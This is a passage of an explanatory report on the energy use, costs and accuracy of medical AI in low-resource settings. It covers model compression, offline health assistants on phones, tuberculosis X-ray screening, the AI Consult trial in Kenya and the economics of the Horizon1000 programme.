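Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. For a layer with a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all, LoRA can add two narrow grids of 4,096 by 16, which multiply together to give a correction for the whole layer. The developer trains only these 131,072 new weights, or 0.8% of the original number. The frozen weights of a 4-billion-weight model take 8 GB at two bytes each, so a hospital could adapt the model on one good consumer GPU. However, two narrow grids can represent only fairly simple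 corrections.

In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to adapt 13 language models to medical exam questions. They measured accuracy and the energy needed to answer the full question set, before and after adaptation. The table shows the results for four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
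| 1.7 billion | 54.8% | 62.2% | 0.023 kWh | 0.036 kWh |
| 4 billion | 68.6% | 74.2% | 0.040 kWh | 0.054 kWh |
| 8 billion | 67.1% | 76.9% | 0.066 kWh | 0.064 kWh |
| 14 billion | 74.7% | 81.0% | 0.077 kWh | 0.089 kWh |

After fine-tuning with LoRA, the model with 4 billion weights did about as well as the unadapted one with 14 billion and used 30% less energy. Sudhi and colleagues' figure excludes the energy used for fine-tuning, so a hospital would have to use the adapted model for some time before saving energy overall.

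Most of the models used more energy after adaptation than before. Software can merge LoRA's corrections into the original weights after training, so that the model needs no extra calculations. If the team kept the corrections separate, those calculations could explain the increase. The runs probably lasted only minutes, so differences in loading time may also have contributed.

Sudhi and colleagues argue that larger models use disproportionately more energy for small gains. Among the adapted Qwen3 models, the largest used 187% more energy than the smallest (0.6 billion weights) and was 64% more accurate. But the extra energy was 0.058 kWh, worth about one US cent, and the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to 19%. A clinic would gladly pay a cent for that improvement, and its main difficulty would be finding a computer with enough memory for the larger model.

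Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Medicine on the Edge* (Nissen, Zagar and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 20 clinical cases worth 1,000 points in total. Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored 465. Aloe, a medical version of it, scored 491, but BioMedical, another medical model of the same size, scored only 333. Medical exam questions make up much of the usual training material, and training on multiple-choice questions may not help a model manage a patient's case.

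### Shrinking a trained model

#### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". The student learns to reproduce the teacher's full output, such as a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 25% chance of tuberculosis, which contains more information than a single correct label. Running the student takes less energy than running the teacher, but distillation saves energy overall only if the student is used enough to offset the energy needed to train the teacher first.

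Thomson and colleagues describe a study of software that outlines vertebrae on CT scans. The student networks were about as accurate as leading models and emitted up to 89% less carbon when processing the test scans. Nguyen and Hy cite another study whose students came within 1% to 2% of their teachers' accuracy, but warn that a student also learns its teacher's errors and may be too small to retain unusual patterns.

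#### Pruning

Pruning a model's least useful weights often saves less energy than expected from the number deleted, because a GPU may still multiply by the resulting zeros unless its software can skip them. In the Aachen pathology study, pruning lowered emissions by 20% to 30% without reducing accuracy.

However, Nguyen and Hy cite work in which pruning made models worse at finding rare diseases in collections of scans, even when the overall score stayed the same. If a disease appears in one scan in 100 and pruning cuts the share of cases a model finds from 90% to 45%, overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

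The risks of pruning could matter most in poorer countries. A disease that is common in a Ugandan clinic may be rare in the European or American scans used to train the model, so pruning could remove the model's ability to detect it. Developers should therefore test a pruned model separately on each important disease.

#### Lower precision

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. To limit the rounding error, the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group, so that the 16 values cover only that group's range. Rounding may still make faint patterns in a scan harder to detect, and a quantised model may be less accurate on images from an unfamiliar machine.

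The memory needed for the weights is easy to calculate:

memory (GB) = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion weights needs 8 GB of memory to store them at 16 bits each, or 2 GB at 4 bits. The quantization scales, the software and the text of the conversation take up additional memory. In Nissen and colleagues' tests, Phi 3 mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, took 2.36 GB at 4 bits, compared with the 1.9 GB calculated from the number of weights alone.

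Phones also reserve part of their memory for other tasks. The table uses the limits that Nissen and colleagues measured on Apple devices. The 4-bit results for phones come from their tests of Phi 3 mini and smaller models, and the other results are calculated.

| Device | Memory | Most that one app can use | 4 billion weights at 4 bits | 4 billion weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 13 | 4 GB | 2.3 GB | no | no |
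| iPhone 12 Pro | 6 GB | 3.9 GB | yes | no |
| iPhone 15 Pro | 8 GB | 5.9 GB | yes | no |
| iPad Pro (2024) | 16 GB | 15.9 GB | yes | yes |
| Desktop with an RTX 3090 | 24 GB on the GPU | about 24 GB | yes | yes |

The iPhone 12 Pro is older than the iPhone 13 but can run the larger model because it has more memory. A clinic choosing a phone for this purpose should therefore check its memory before its processor's age or speed.

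Reducing a model's precision from 16 bits to 4 seems to have little effect on its accuracy. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested this for an assistant that answers nurse-midwives' questions in Zanzibar. At each precision, the model answered the same 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, and a second language model compared the answers with a list of key facts for each case. At 16 bits, the answers contained 32.0% of the key facts, and 15.4% of the answers were potentially harmful or worse. At 4 bits, the figures were 32.8% and 16.4%. The difference in harm amounts to about three answers, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

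That result applies to one language model. Nguyen and Hy also mention a study that recommended 8 bits for medical images because accuracy stayed above 80%. That recommendation is hard to judge without knowing the accuracy before rounding, since a fall from 95% to 81% would not be worth the savings.

### Designing a smaller model

Developers can also choose a smaller design from the start. A standard image layer combines each pixel with its neighbours across every channel (a channel is one map of features, such as edges) in a single step. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 pixel window, this takes 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. A depthwise separable layer filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels, which takes 3 × 3 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,672 weights, about an eighth as many.

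As the results for the lighter kidney-tumour networks showed, fewer weights do not guarantee lower energy use. Speed can also differ widely between models of similar size. In Nguyen and Hy's comparison of two image models on an iPhone 12, MobileOne, with 2.1 million weights, took 0.79 milliseconds per image, while MobileViT, with 2.3 million, took 7.3 milliseconds, partly because it keeps rearranging its data. The only reliable way to test a model's speed and energy use is to run it on the device the clinic will use.

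#### A heart-scan model

Bohoran, Parke and colleagues (2023), in *Resource efficient aortic distensibility calculation by end to end spatiotemporal learning*, designed a network to outline the aorta, the body's main artery, on MRI films of a beating heart. Doctors use the outlines to calculate how far the aorta stretches:

distensibility = (largest area − smallest area) ÷ (smallest area × pulse pressure)

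A low value means a stiff aorta and a higher risk of heart disease. The result depends on the difference between two areas, so small errors in the outlines matter. If the aorta expands from 600 to 720 square millimetres, an error of 30 square millimetres in one area changes the difference by a quarter.

The team adapted an existing network design to process the frames of a film together. They used a quarter as many filters (the small grids of weights that detect patterns), kept one of three densely connected blocks, and put the component that links the frames in one place instead of three. They call this pruning, although they trained the smaller network from scratch rather than removing weights from a trained one. They used 424 scans of 376 people from three British centres and held back 84 of the scans for testing.

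| | New model | Previous best model | Untrimmed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score, ascending aorta | 0.989 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| Average error in area | 7.3 mm² | 32.3 mm² | 30.7 mm² |
| Training time | 6.8 hours | 35.2 hours | 63.1 hours |
| Electricity for training | 6.0 kWh | 23.2 kWh | 39.6 kWh |
| Emissions from training | 2.1 kg | 5.8 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Time per image in use | 2.8 ms | 7.5 ms | 12.3 ms |

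The smallest network was the most accurate, and accuracy fell when the team restored any of the parts they had removed. They suspect that the larger versions overfitted, meaning they memorised details of the training scans that did not apply to new patients. A large network may have too much capacity for a training set of only a few hundred scans.

Better labels also helped. The new model learned from outlines on every frame of each film, whereas the previous best model needed them on only two. When Bohoran and colleagues instead trained their network on outlines that software had copied from two frames to the rest, its average error in area rose to 30.0 square millimetres, almost as high as the older model's. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore came from experts' work, although software did part of the outlining. Hospitals with few specialists might find this expert work harder to provide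 than the electricity.

The new model used 3.9 times less electricity than the previous best model but emitted only 2.8 times less carbon, because the grid's electricity happened to be dirtier when it was trained. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives about 350 grams per kWh for the new model and about 250 for the older one. These rates differ because the tracking software used live figures for the grid. With the same electricity, the new model's emissions would also have been 3.9 times lower.

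The absolute figures are less certain. The total for training the new model implies an average draw of 884 watts, but the team used a GPU rated at 300 watts. The total must either include much other equipment or be too high. It also covers only the final training run, not the earlier trials.

At 20 US cents per kWh, the 17 kWh saved would be worth about $3.40. The 28 hours saved may matter more, because at the outage rate recorded in Nigerian clinics, there would be about three power cuts during a 35-hour run and often none during a seven-hour run. Renting a GPU at $2.20 an hour would cost $15 for the shorter run instead of $77.

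### What the systematic review found

Thomson and colleagues reviewed radiology studies that used machine learning and discussed its effect on the environment. They found 18 among 4,449 records. Six of the 18 reported measurements, including the study by Bohoran and colleagues. One of the six gave its results only in a graph from which the reviewers could not extract numbers.

The efficient models cut carbon emissions by a factor of 2.19 to 17.15 (median 7.81) and energy use by a factor of 1.60 to 751.62 (median 3.22) compared with leading alternatives. Their clinical performance was similar or better in every comparison.

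With the same electricity supply, greater efficiency cuts energy use and carbon emissions by the same factor. The medians differ because they come from different sets of comparisons, 16 for carbon and 16 for energy, and only some studies reported both, so they don't show that efficiency reduces carbon more than energy. The 16 carbon comparisons come from only three studies.

The 752-fold saving came from a study of an experimental chip and applied to compressing chest X-rays, not to a whole diagnosis. The study seems to have taken its figures for ordinary chips from earlier papers rather than new tests. This one result raises the average energy saving to 70-fold, so the median is a much better guide.

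All six studies tested models that their developers had built to be efficient. Developers would have had less reason to publish if their model had proved inaccurate or saved no energy, so the typical saving is probably smaller than the review suggests. Only two studies named the software they used to track emissions, and the other four did not explain how they calculated their results. One reported its energy use in watts, which measure power, not energy. Three studies measured only training and three measured only use, so none covered a model's whole life.

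The review also left out many lean models because their developers wanted them to run on phones or in places with little equipment and did not mention the environment. Studies of these models may be the most useful to a poor clinic. Thomson and colleagues also found no study that compared the emissions of care with and without AI. The figures therefore show that some models use much less energy than others, but not that adopting one lowers a hospital's emissions, especially if lower costs lead the hospital to use AI more often (the rebound effect).

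### Language models that work offline

Since 2025, developers have tested small language models on ordinary phones and laptops, so that health workers can ask questions without an internet connection. The models usually have 1 billion to 8 billion weights, each stored in about 4 bits.

Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested an Android app that answers questions about pregnancy, newborn care and vaccination. They work for HelpMum, the organisation behind the app, and designed it with Nigeria in mind. They compared two models, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights and Google's larger Gemma 4 E2B, in 45 simulated conversations. Qwen was about twice as fast and used 1.7 GB of memory, compared with 4.2 GB for Gemma. But it often lost track of what the user had said earlier, and scored 2.18 out of 4 for remembering context, while Gemma scored 3.89. The team chose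 Gemma because a follow-up question about a fever has a different answer if the user said three messages earlier that the baby is a week old.

Clinicians then rated Gemma's answers to 150 questions and accepted 147. Of the other three, two were not good enough and one contained a possible critical error. The clinicians agreed very little when rating the same answers, so small differences in score are not meaningful. Nobody has yet tested the app's effect on patients.

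In a test of only nine questions on a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory, half of the answers took less than 14.3 seconds and the slowest took 25.5 seconds. On a simulated phone with 4 GB, the system shut Gemma down as it was starting. The smaller model started but had not finished its first full answer after ten minutes. Neither model is therefore usable for now on cheap phones with 4 GB or less.

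Ren's assistant for Zanzibar uses a larger version of Gemma, which takes up 3.66 GB, and can search 87 clinical guidelines stored on the device. A typical answer took 43 seconds on an expensive tablet with 16 GB of memory, or 19 seconds when the model ran on the tablet's graphics chip. These times are probably too low, because Ren later changed the instructions, which made the answers longer.

With the original instructions, the model's only advice in 33% of cases was to see a doctor, which does not help the nurse on duty. Ren rewrote the instructions to state that the user was a clinician and to ask for first steps before any referral. Without retraining, this lowered the share of such replies to 3% and raised the share of key facts in the answers from 14% to 28%. However, potentially harmful answers rose from 13% to 16%.

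Searching the guidelines did not help on average. With the same new instructions, the model included 33% of the key facts without the guidelines and 28% with them. Ren concludes that the search usually finds relevant text but a small model uses it poorly.

Clinicians accepted 98% of answers from the smaller Gemma, while the larger one included only 28% of the key facts. These scores are hard to compare because many of HelpMum's questions were about general information, whereas the Kenyan cases involved treating a particular patient. An answer can also be acceptable without containing every fact on an expert's list. Until developers test their models on the same questions, a high score for one app does not prove that it is better than another.

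*HandsOnAid* (2026) describes a third assistant, a first-aid model that took 14.9 seconds per answer offline on a Google Pixel 7 Pro. Its best score in the paper's own test was only 2.51 out of 5, although the judges gave full marks to expert answers hidden among the model's.

#### Power use

Energy is rarely the main obstacle to running a model on a phone. If a phone drew 6 watts for the 14.3 seconds the HelpMum app took to produce an answer, that answer would use about 0.024 watt-hours. Fifty answers a day would use 1.2 watt-hours, less than a tenth of a typical phone battery's capacity.

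Shorter answers save energy as well as time. *MedPsy* (2026) compares a medical model with 4 billion weights to the general model it came from, both running on an Apple M5 Pro laptop chip. The medical model produced 738 tokens per answer, compared with 2,727 for the general model. Both generated tokens at about the same speed, so the time per answer fell from 34.6 to 8.75 seconds and the estimated energy from 917 to 232 joules (0.064 watt-hours).

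A clinic may not need a model that generates text to answer common questions. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2025) describes a small program that recognises a patient's question and returns an answer that staff have written in advance. It used about 2 milliwatt-hours per question, while a language model with 8 billion weights used 168 to write one sentence of small talk. The program can't make up a wrong dose, but it may choose the wrong answer from its list or have no suitable one.

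HelpMum already stores 21,673 checked questions and answers on the phone, so it could try the same approach. In its tests, however, passages that looked relevant sometimes dealt with a different problem, and they made four of 74 answers worse.

### Would poorer patients get second-rate models?

If rich hospitals use the largest models while poor clinics use whatever fits on a phone, patients who already receive worse care may also receive worse advice. Evidence from language models supports this concern. When Ren tested models on the Kenyan cases, 26% of answers were harmful from a model with 2 billion weights, 16% with 4 billion, and 6% to 9% with 26 to 33 billion. A model with 397 billion weights, given the same guidelines and instructions as the Zanzibar assistant, included 42% of the key facts, compared with 28% for the assistant.

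The objection is weaker for images. The best heart-scan model was also the smallest, and an old, simple network beat a newer, larger one on kidney cancers in Aachen. When a task is narrow and there are few training scans, a small model can perform as well as a larger one.

Supporters of small models can reply that a nurse in a clinic without an internet connection can't use the largest model. Without a small one, the nurse may have only a long printed guideline, a colleague on the phone or nothing. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited training, heavy patient loads and poor access to current guidance among these workers' problems. On this view, clinics should use a model if patients do better with it than without it, even if a better model exists elsewhere.

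This is the right comparison, but it needs evidence about present care. Judging a model that gives potentially harmful answers 16% of the time also requires knowing how often nurses working alone give harmful advice, and how often they would notice the model's mistakes. A confidently stated wrong dose could mislead a nurse who would otherwise have looked up the right one.

Researchers have begun to make such comparisons. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from five language models with those of local clinicians, using questions collected from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using 507 Kenyan cases. But most of the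 models in both studies were large, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and do not fit on a phone, so a good result for them would not be evidence that a model with 4 billion weights is safe.

Munnee and colleagues came closer to real use by comparing the answers Nigerian health workers gave with and without help from ChatGPT-3.5. This language model is several years old and needs an internet connection.

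A district hospital could run a mid-sized model on its own computer, as an option between a small model on a phone and a large one in a distant data centre. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion weights needs about 15 GB, which fits on a GPU with 24 GB. In Ren's tests, models of about that size gave roughly half as many harmful answers as the small model on the tablet, and much larger models did no better at including the key facts. A $3,000 workstation could serve the hospital's wards over a local network without an internet connection. Nearby clinics could also use it whenever they had a signal, and use the small model otherwise.

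"Better than nothing" can be a poor standard if it becomes permanent. A health ministry might treat a cheap assistant as a reason to train fewer midwives, which could leave patients worse off than before. Nurses in Zanzibar would also have to use the assistant in English. Ren withdrew the Swahili version because nobody had tested its safety. A planned field test did not go ahead, and it is still unknown whether the assistant helps nurses give better care.

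## What deployed systems have cost and achieved

Some AI systems are already used with patients in poorer countries, and their budgets are a more direct test of whether computing costs keep such systems out of clinics. The budgets show what users had to pay for, but the test is biased because it excludes clinics that could not afford the computing.

### Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis

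Tuberculosis can show up on a chest X-ray before a person feels ill, but many countries where the disease is common have few radiologists. Software can instead read each X-ray and give it a score, and anyone who scores above a chosen threshold has their sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) tested in a laboratory. In 2021, WHO advised that screening programmes may use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

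The age limit matters because children's chests look different from adults'. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for detecting enlarged hearts that was trained on adults and was wrong about nearly half of infants.

The largest known buyer is the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its chief executive, Peter Sands, said in January 2026 that it had put $170 million into AI-based tuberculosis screening over four years (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). Some of the screening took place in Chad, where mobile clinics visited camps for Sudanese refugees. Sands called the impact "very significant" but did not say how many people were screened or how many cases were found.

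#### When screening pays for itself

The camps had no radiologists, so the alternatives to the software were to test everyone's sputum or to screen nobody. A radiologist's fee is therefore not a sensible comparison for the software's price.

Suppose a team screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis, and each sputum test costs $8. Testing everyone costs $8,000. If software that reads chest X-rays catches 90% of the cases and correctly clears 70% of the healthy people, it sends 9 + 297 = 306 people for a test, which costs $2,448. The team misses one case and spends about $5,550 less on sputum tests, or $5.55 per person screened. Screening this way saves money overall only if the X-ray and software cost less than $5.55 per person.

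The break-even volume follows from the fixed costs:

break-even volume = fixed cost per year ÷ saving per person

If the X-ray unit, laptop and licence cost $12,000 a year, the team has to screen about 2,200 people a year to break even, excluding operators' pay. These prices are invented, so a real programme would need to use its own.

The software licence is the hardest price to establish. Nievelstein and colleagues note that vendors of imaging software may charge by the year or by the scan, but they give no price for tuberculosis software. The licence price cannot be worked out from the Global Fund's $170 million either, because Sands did not divide that sum between software, X-ray units and staff.

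The computing costs almost nothing. Nievelstein and colleagues cite tuberculosis screening with portable X-ray units as evidence that software can analyse images on the spot and send the results once there is a connection. A 60-watt laptop that took ten seconds per image would use 0.17 watt-hours on each one, which would cost less than a hundredth of a cent even at 42 cents per kWh, the highest solar price in the earlier estimate. The X-ray equipment and the people who run it probably cost the most.

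### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and treat people without a doctor present. As they type their notes, a program called AI Consult sends the text, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern, and the clinical officer can follow or ignore the accompanying advice.

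According to Michigan Public (2026), Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping to catch a probable heart defect in an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. A specialist later confirmed the finding. This case shows that the tool can help, but a single case can't establish how often it does.

#### The 2025 study

OpenAI and Penda compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not, across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It estimates that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

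If preventing 22,000 diagnostic errors a year reduces the total by 16%, Penda's clinicians would otherwise make diagnostic errors in about 138,000 visits a year. The same calculation gives about 223,000 visits with treatment errors.

The supplier and its customer both stood to gain from a good result. An error in the notes also doesn't always harm the patient, since many illnesses get better whatever the clinician writes. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* welcomes the promise of such tools but questions whether people are being honest about how much work remains.

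Korom and colleagues add that the results depended on fitting the tool into clinicians' routine and encouraging them to use it. Both take staff time, which the price per model query does not include.

#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

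Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. But the uncertainty range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

The adjustment changed the direction of the result. Without it, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, possibly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. In Kawangware, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult, compared with 90 of 675 at the Pipeline clinic. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

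The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Two independent academics hired by PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, calculated that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients. Penda's regular audits and feedback may also have left less room for improvement than in a rural public clinic.

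Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed clinicians' notes from 2,000 visits and judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate more often when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and 4% unsafe to some degree.

Yet clinicians followed that advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The doctors judged the clinician's choice to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. A cheaper or faster model would not have solved this. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, called it "much more challenging" to turn better decisions into measurable benefit for patients, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

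#### Four cents a patient

Agweyu and colleagues put the average cost of using GPT-4o at $0.04 per patient, or about $190 for the whole AI group. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's central estimate, model fees would come to $8 per failure prevented.

Spending on antibiotics was also $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, a difference nearly four times the model's cost. Agweyu and colleagues made that comparison after the trial and did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran, so it needs confirmation. The clinic pays for the model but may not receive the saving, because patients or their insurers usually pay for medicine at a private clinic.

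Electricity makes up little of the four cents. If a visit triggered ten requests and each used 0.6 watt-hours, like a short chatbot answer, the visit would use 6 watt-hours. At 20 cents per kWh, that electricity would cost about a tenth of a cent, and generating it from gas would emit 3 grams of carbon dioxide.

The price is low partly because Penda's clinics already had the computers, internet connections and online medical record that the system needs. Agweyu and colleagues did not calculate the total cost of owning the system, and they warn that doing so could lead to a different conclusion about cost.

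According to their paper, a demonstration copy for outside testers costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host. That isn't what a clinic pays, but $500 would cover the model fees for 12,500 patients, so hosting the surrounding software can easily cost more than the model.

### Horizon1000

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028. The tools are meant to help with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and to provide medical information in local languages, according to GeekWire (2026).

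OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the commitment as $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support". OpenAI does not say how much of this is money and how much is the value of its own products and advice. Zawya's *Gates, OpenAI to drive AI adoption by health clinics* (2026) reports that OpenAI will supply the technology and expertise, and the foundation will oversee the work with African governments.

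The total averages $50,000 per clinic. At Penda's rate, a clinic with 9,000 visits a year would spend $360 a year on model use. Over two years that is $720, or 1.4% of the $50,000. The programme's tools may do more than AI Consult and so cost more to run, but even at ten times the price, model use would take only about a seventh of the money.

There is little public information about progress. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026) reported that Rwanda planned to start with more than 50 clinics, about 5% of the target. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria were to follow. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the programme as starting with a Rwandan pilot, and did not say how many clinics it had reached. There seem to be no published results for patients.

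Rwanda is also an easier place to start than most. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said internet access reaches about 97% of the population. A successful pilot there would therefore not prove that the programme can work in clinics without reliable power or an internet connection.

### Where the money goes

The table shows what is known about each system's cost. A dash means that the sources discussed here give no figure.

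| Item | Tuberculosis software | AI Consult | Horizon1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | under $0.0001 of electricity per scan (calculated) | $0.04 per patient | — |
| Devices | — | already in the clinics | — |
| Power and network | no connection needed during screening | already in the clinics | — |
| Licences | — | — | — |
| Integration | — | — | — |
| Training and oversight | — | — | — |
| Total | $170 million over four years | — | up to $50 million |
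| Probably the largest item | X-ray equipment or staff | staff time | work in the clinics |

The last row is a judgement, because nobody has published the figures needed to check it. Nievelstein and colleagues know of no complete analysis of what medical AI costs from first evaluation to safety monitoring. They suggest that hospitals separate one-off costs, such as security reviews and connections to existing software, from yearly licences and maintenance.

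#### An invented clinic

This example shows how the items might compare at a clinic that has 9,000 visits a year and uses a tool like AI Consult. Only the price of model use comes from the trial.

| Item | Cost per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the tool's advice | $1,040 | a senior clinician, 2 hours a week at $10 an hour |
| Model use | $360 | 4 cents per visit |
| Internet | $360 | $30 a month |
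| Two laptops | $250 | $500 each, lasting four years |
| Training | $144 | three people, two days a year, at $3 an hour |
| Electricity | $75 | laptops and a router, at 20 cents per kWh |
| Total | $2,229 | about 25 cents per visit |

Using the model makes up 16% of the total cost, and checking its advice makes up almost half. Adding the cost of licences for the medical record and of connecting it to the model would reduce the model's share further. A clinic could save money by not checking the advice, but then nobody would notice if the advice got worse.

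#### The estimate of $1.7 million

Nievelstein and colleagues cite one report in which a health system put the cost of an AI platform with four tools at $1.7 million over five years. That averages $425,000 per tool, or $85,000 per tool each year. The total includes labour, the health system's internal costs and the yearly service fee, but Nievelstein and colleagues do not break it down.

Spread over a year, $85,000 comes to 85 cents per scan at 100,000 scans, but $116 per scan at two scans a day, which few poorer clinics could pay. A small clinic would not need everything a large health system buys, but some costs, such as a security review, are almost as high when there are few patients.

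The health system expected the tools to bring in more money than they cost, because they led to additional procedures. That works where hospitals are paid for each procedure. In a public hospital with a fixed budget, an additional procedure is another expense, even if the patient needs it. The same software could therefore make a profit in one country and a loss in another, even if computing costs the same in both.

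### Depending on a foreign supplier

Penda did not train a model or buy GPUs. OpenAI had already paid for the training and spreads the cost of its hardware over very many customers. For a single clinic, using a hosted model is usually cheaper than running one locally. A $3,000 workstation that lasts five years costs $600 a year, and 830 kWh of idle electricity adds about $166. If the hosted model costs four cents a visit, the clinic would need more than 19,000 visits a year before the workstation became cheaper, and someone would still have to maintain it.

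Several clinics sharing a workstation could reach that number, but they would have to use a smaller model, and the trial's results would not apply to it.

#### Prices and versions

Customers cannot download GPT-4o, and OpenAI can change its price, replace it or stop offering it. If the price rose fourfold, using the model would cost $0.16 per patient, slightly more than the apparent saving on antibiotics. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall, so sudden withdrawal may be a greater risk than a price rise.

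A new version also makes the existing evidence less useful. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release and describe their results as a benchmark for that time. A newer model may well be better, but a clinic that switches to it can't assume that the share of unsafe advice will stay at 4%. The clinic has to check this itself, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its responsibility.

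Penda also depends on EasyClinic, whose proprietary medical record software contains AI Consult. Anyone who wants to use the whole system commercially has to negotiate terms. The instructions for GPT-4o are public, so another clinic network could try them with a different model, but it would still have to connect that model to its own records and test the result.

Software that runs offline avoids some of these problems. A tuberculosis program on a laptop keeps working if the internet fails or the company changes its online service. But the licence may expire, and Nievelstein and colleagues point out that many vendors have no local office for repairs and updates.

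#### Connections and patient data

A language model used over the internet transfers little data but needs a live connection. If each visit sent and received 100 kilobytes of text, 9,000 visits would use 0.9 gigabytes and cost about $1.80 at $2 per gigabyte. Sending one 10-megabyte chest X-ray per visit would use 90 gigabytes and cost $180. Offline software therefore suits X-rays particularly well. The main risk for a text assistant is losing the connection during a visit, as happened to nurses in the Thai eye clinics.

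Sending notes abroad also requires permission and trust. Penda removed names, contact details and identity numbers from the text before it reached the model. For hospitals elsewhere, Nievelstein and colleagues regard unclear rules on storing health data in the cloud as a major barrier. They do not think a local computer is automatically safer, because it needs regular updates and someone on site who can secure it.

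They also warn that companies in rich countries may use poorer patients' scans to build products that those patients' hospitals cannot afford. One response is a non-profit data trust set up by RAD-AID, a radiology charity. Hospitals contribute anonymised scans, and RAD-AID looks for developers who will give those hospitals the resulting software free.

#### Subsidies

OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing AI Consult. The figure of four cents per patient does not reflect the credits, because Agweyu and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the amount of text by the model's unit price. The credits lowered the cost of development by an undisclosed amount. A clinic network without such help would have to pay for that work itself.

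Larger subsidies are coming. The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, about 40% of it on health, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). The health share would be about $400 million, but it also has to fund drug and vaccine discovery, so only part of it will reach clinics.

Donors have promoted AI while governments have cut other aid. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that Horizon1000 began about a year after the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and that nobody has tested whether AI can make up for such losses. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, believes that efficiencies from AI cannot replace the billions that governments have cut from global health, according to Bishop (2026) in *Gates Foundation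 bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

Suzman also writes in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that a few wealthy countries hold most of AI's data, infrastructure and funding. Horizon1000 could add to that concentration because it relies on an American company's technology. A country can reduce the risk by using more than one supplier. Ingabire said Rwanda was also talking to Anthropic, another American company, about a system for planning health services. That would give the government more bargaining power, although both suppliers would still be foreign.

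Bill Gates wants Africans to have a free AI health adviser, so someone else would have to pay for it. At four cents per consultation, two consultations a year for each of Rwanda's roughly 14 million people would cost about $1.1 million, which a government or donor could probably pay.

The rest of the system may be harder to sustain. Adegoke cites critics who worry about maintenance costs once the initial funding runs out. If a tenth of Horizon1000's $50,000 per clinic were needed every year, 1,000 clinics would need $5 million a year. Model use would account for $360,000 of that, at Penda's rate and 9,000 visits per clinic a year.

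## Which emissions a research project should count

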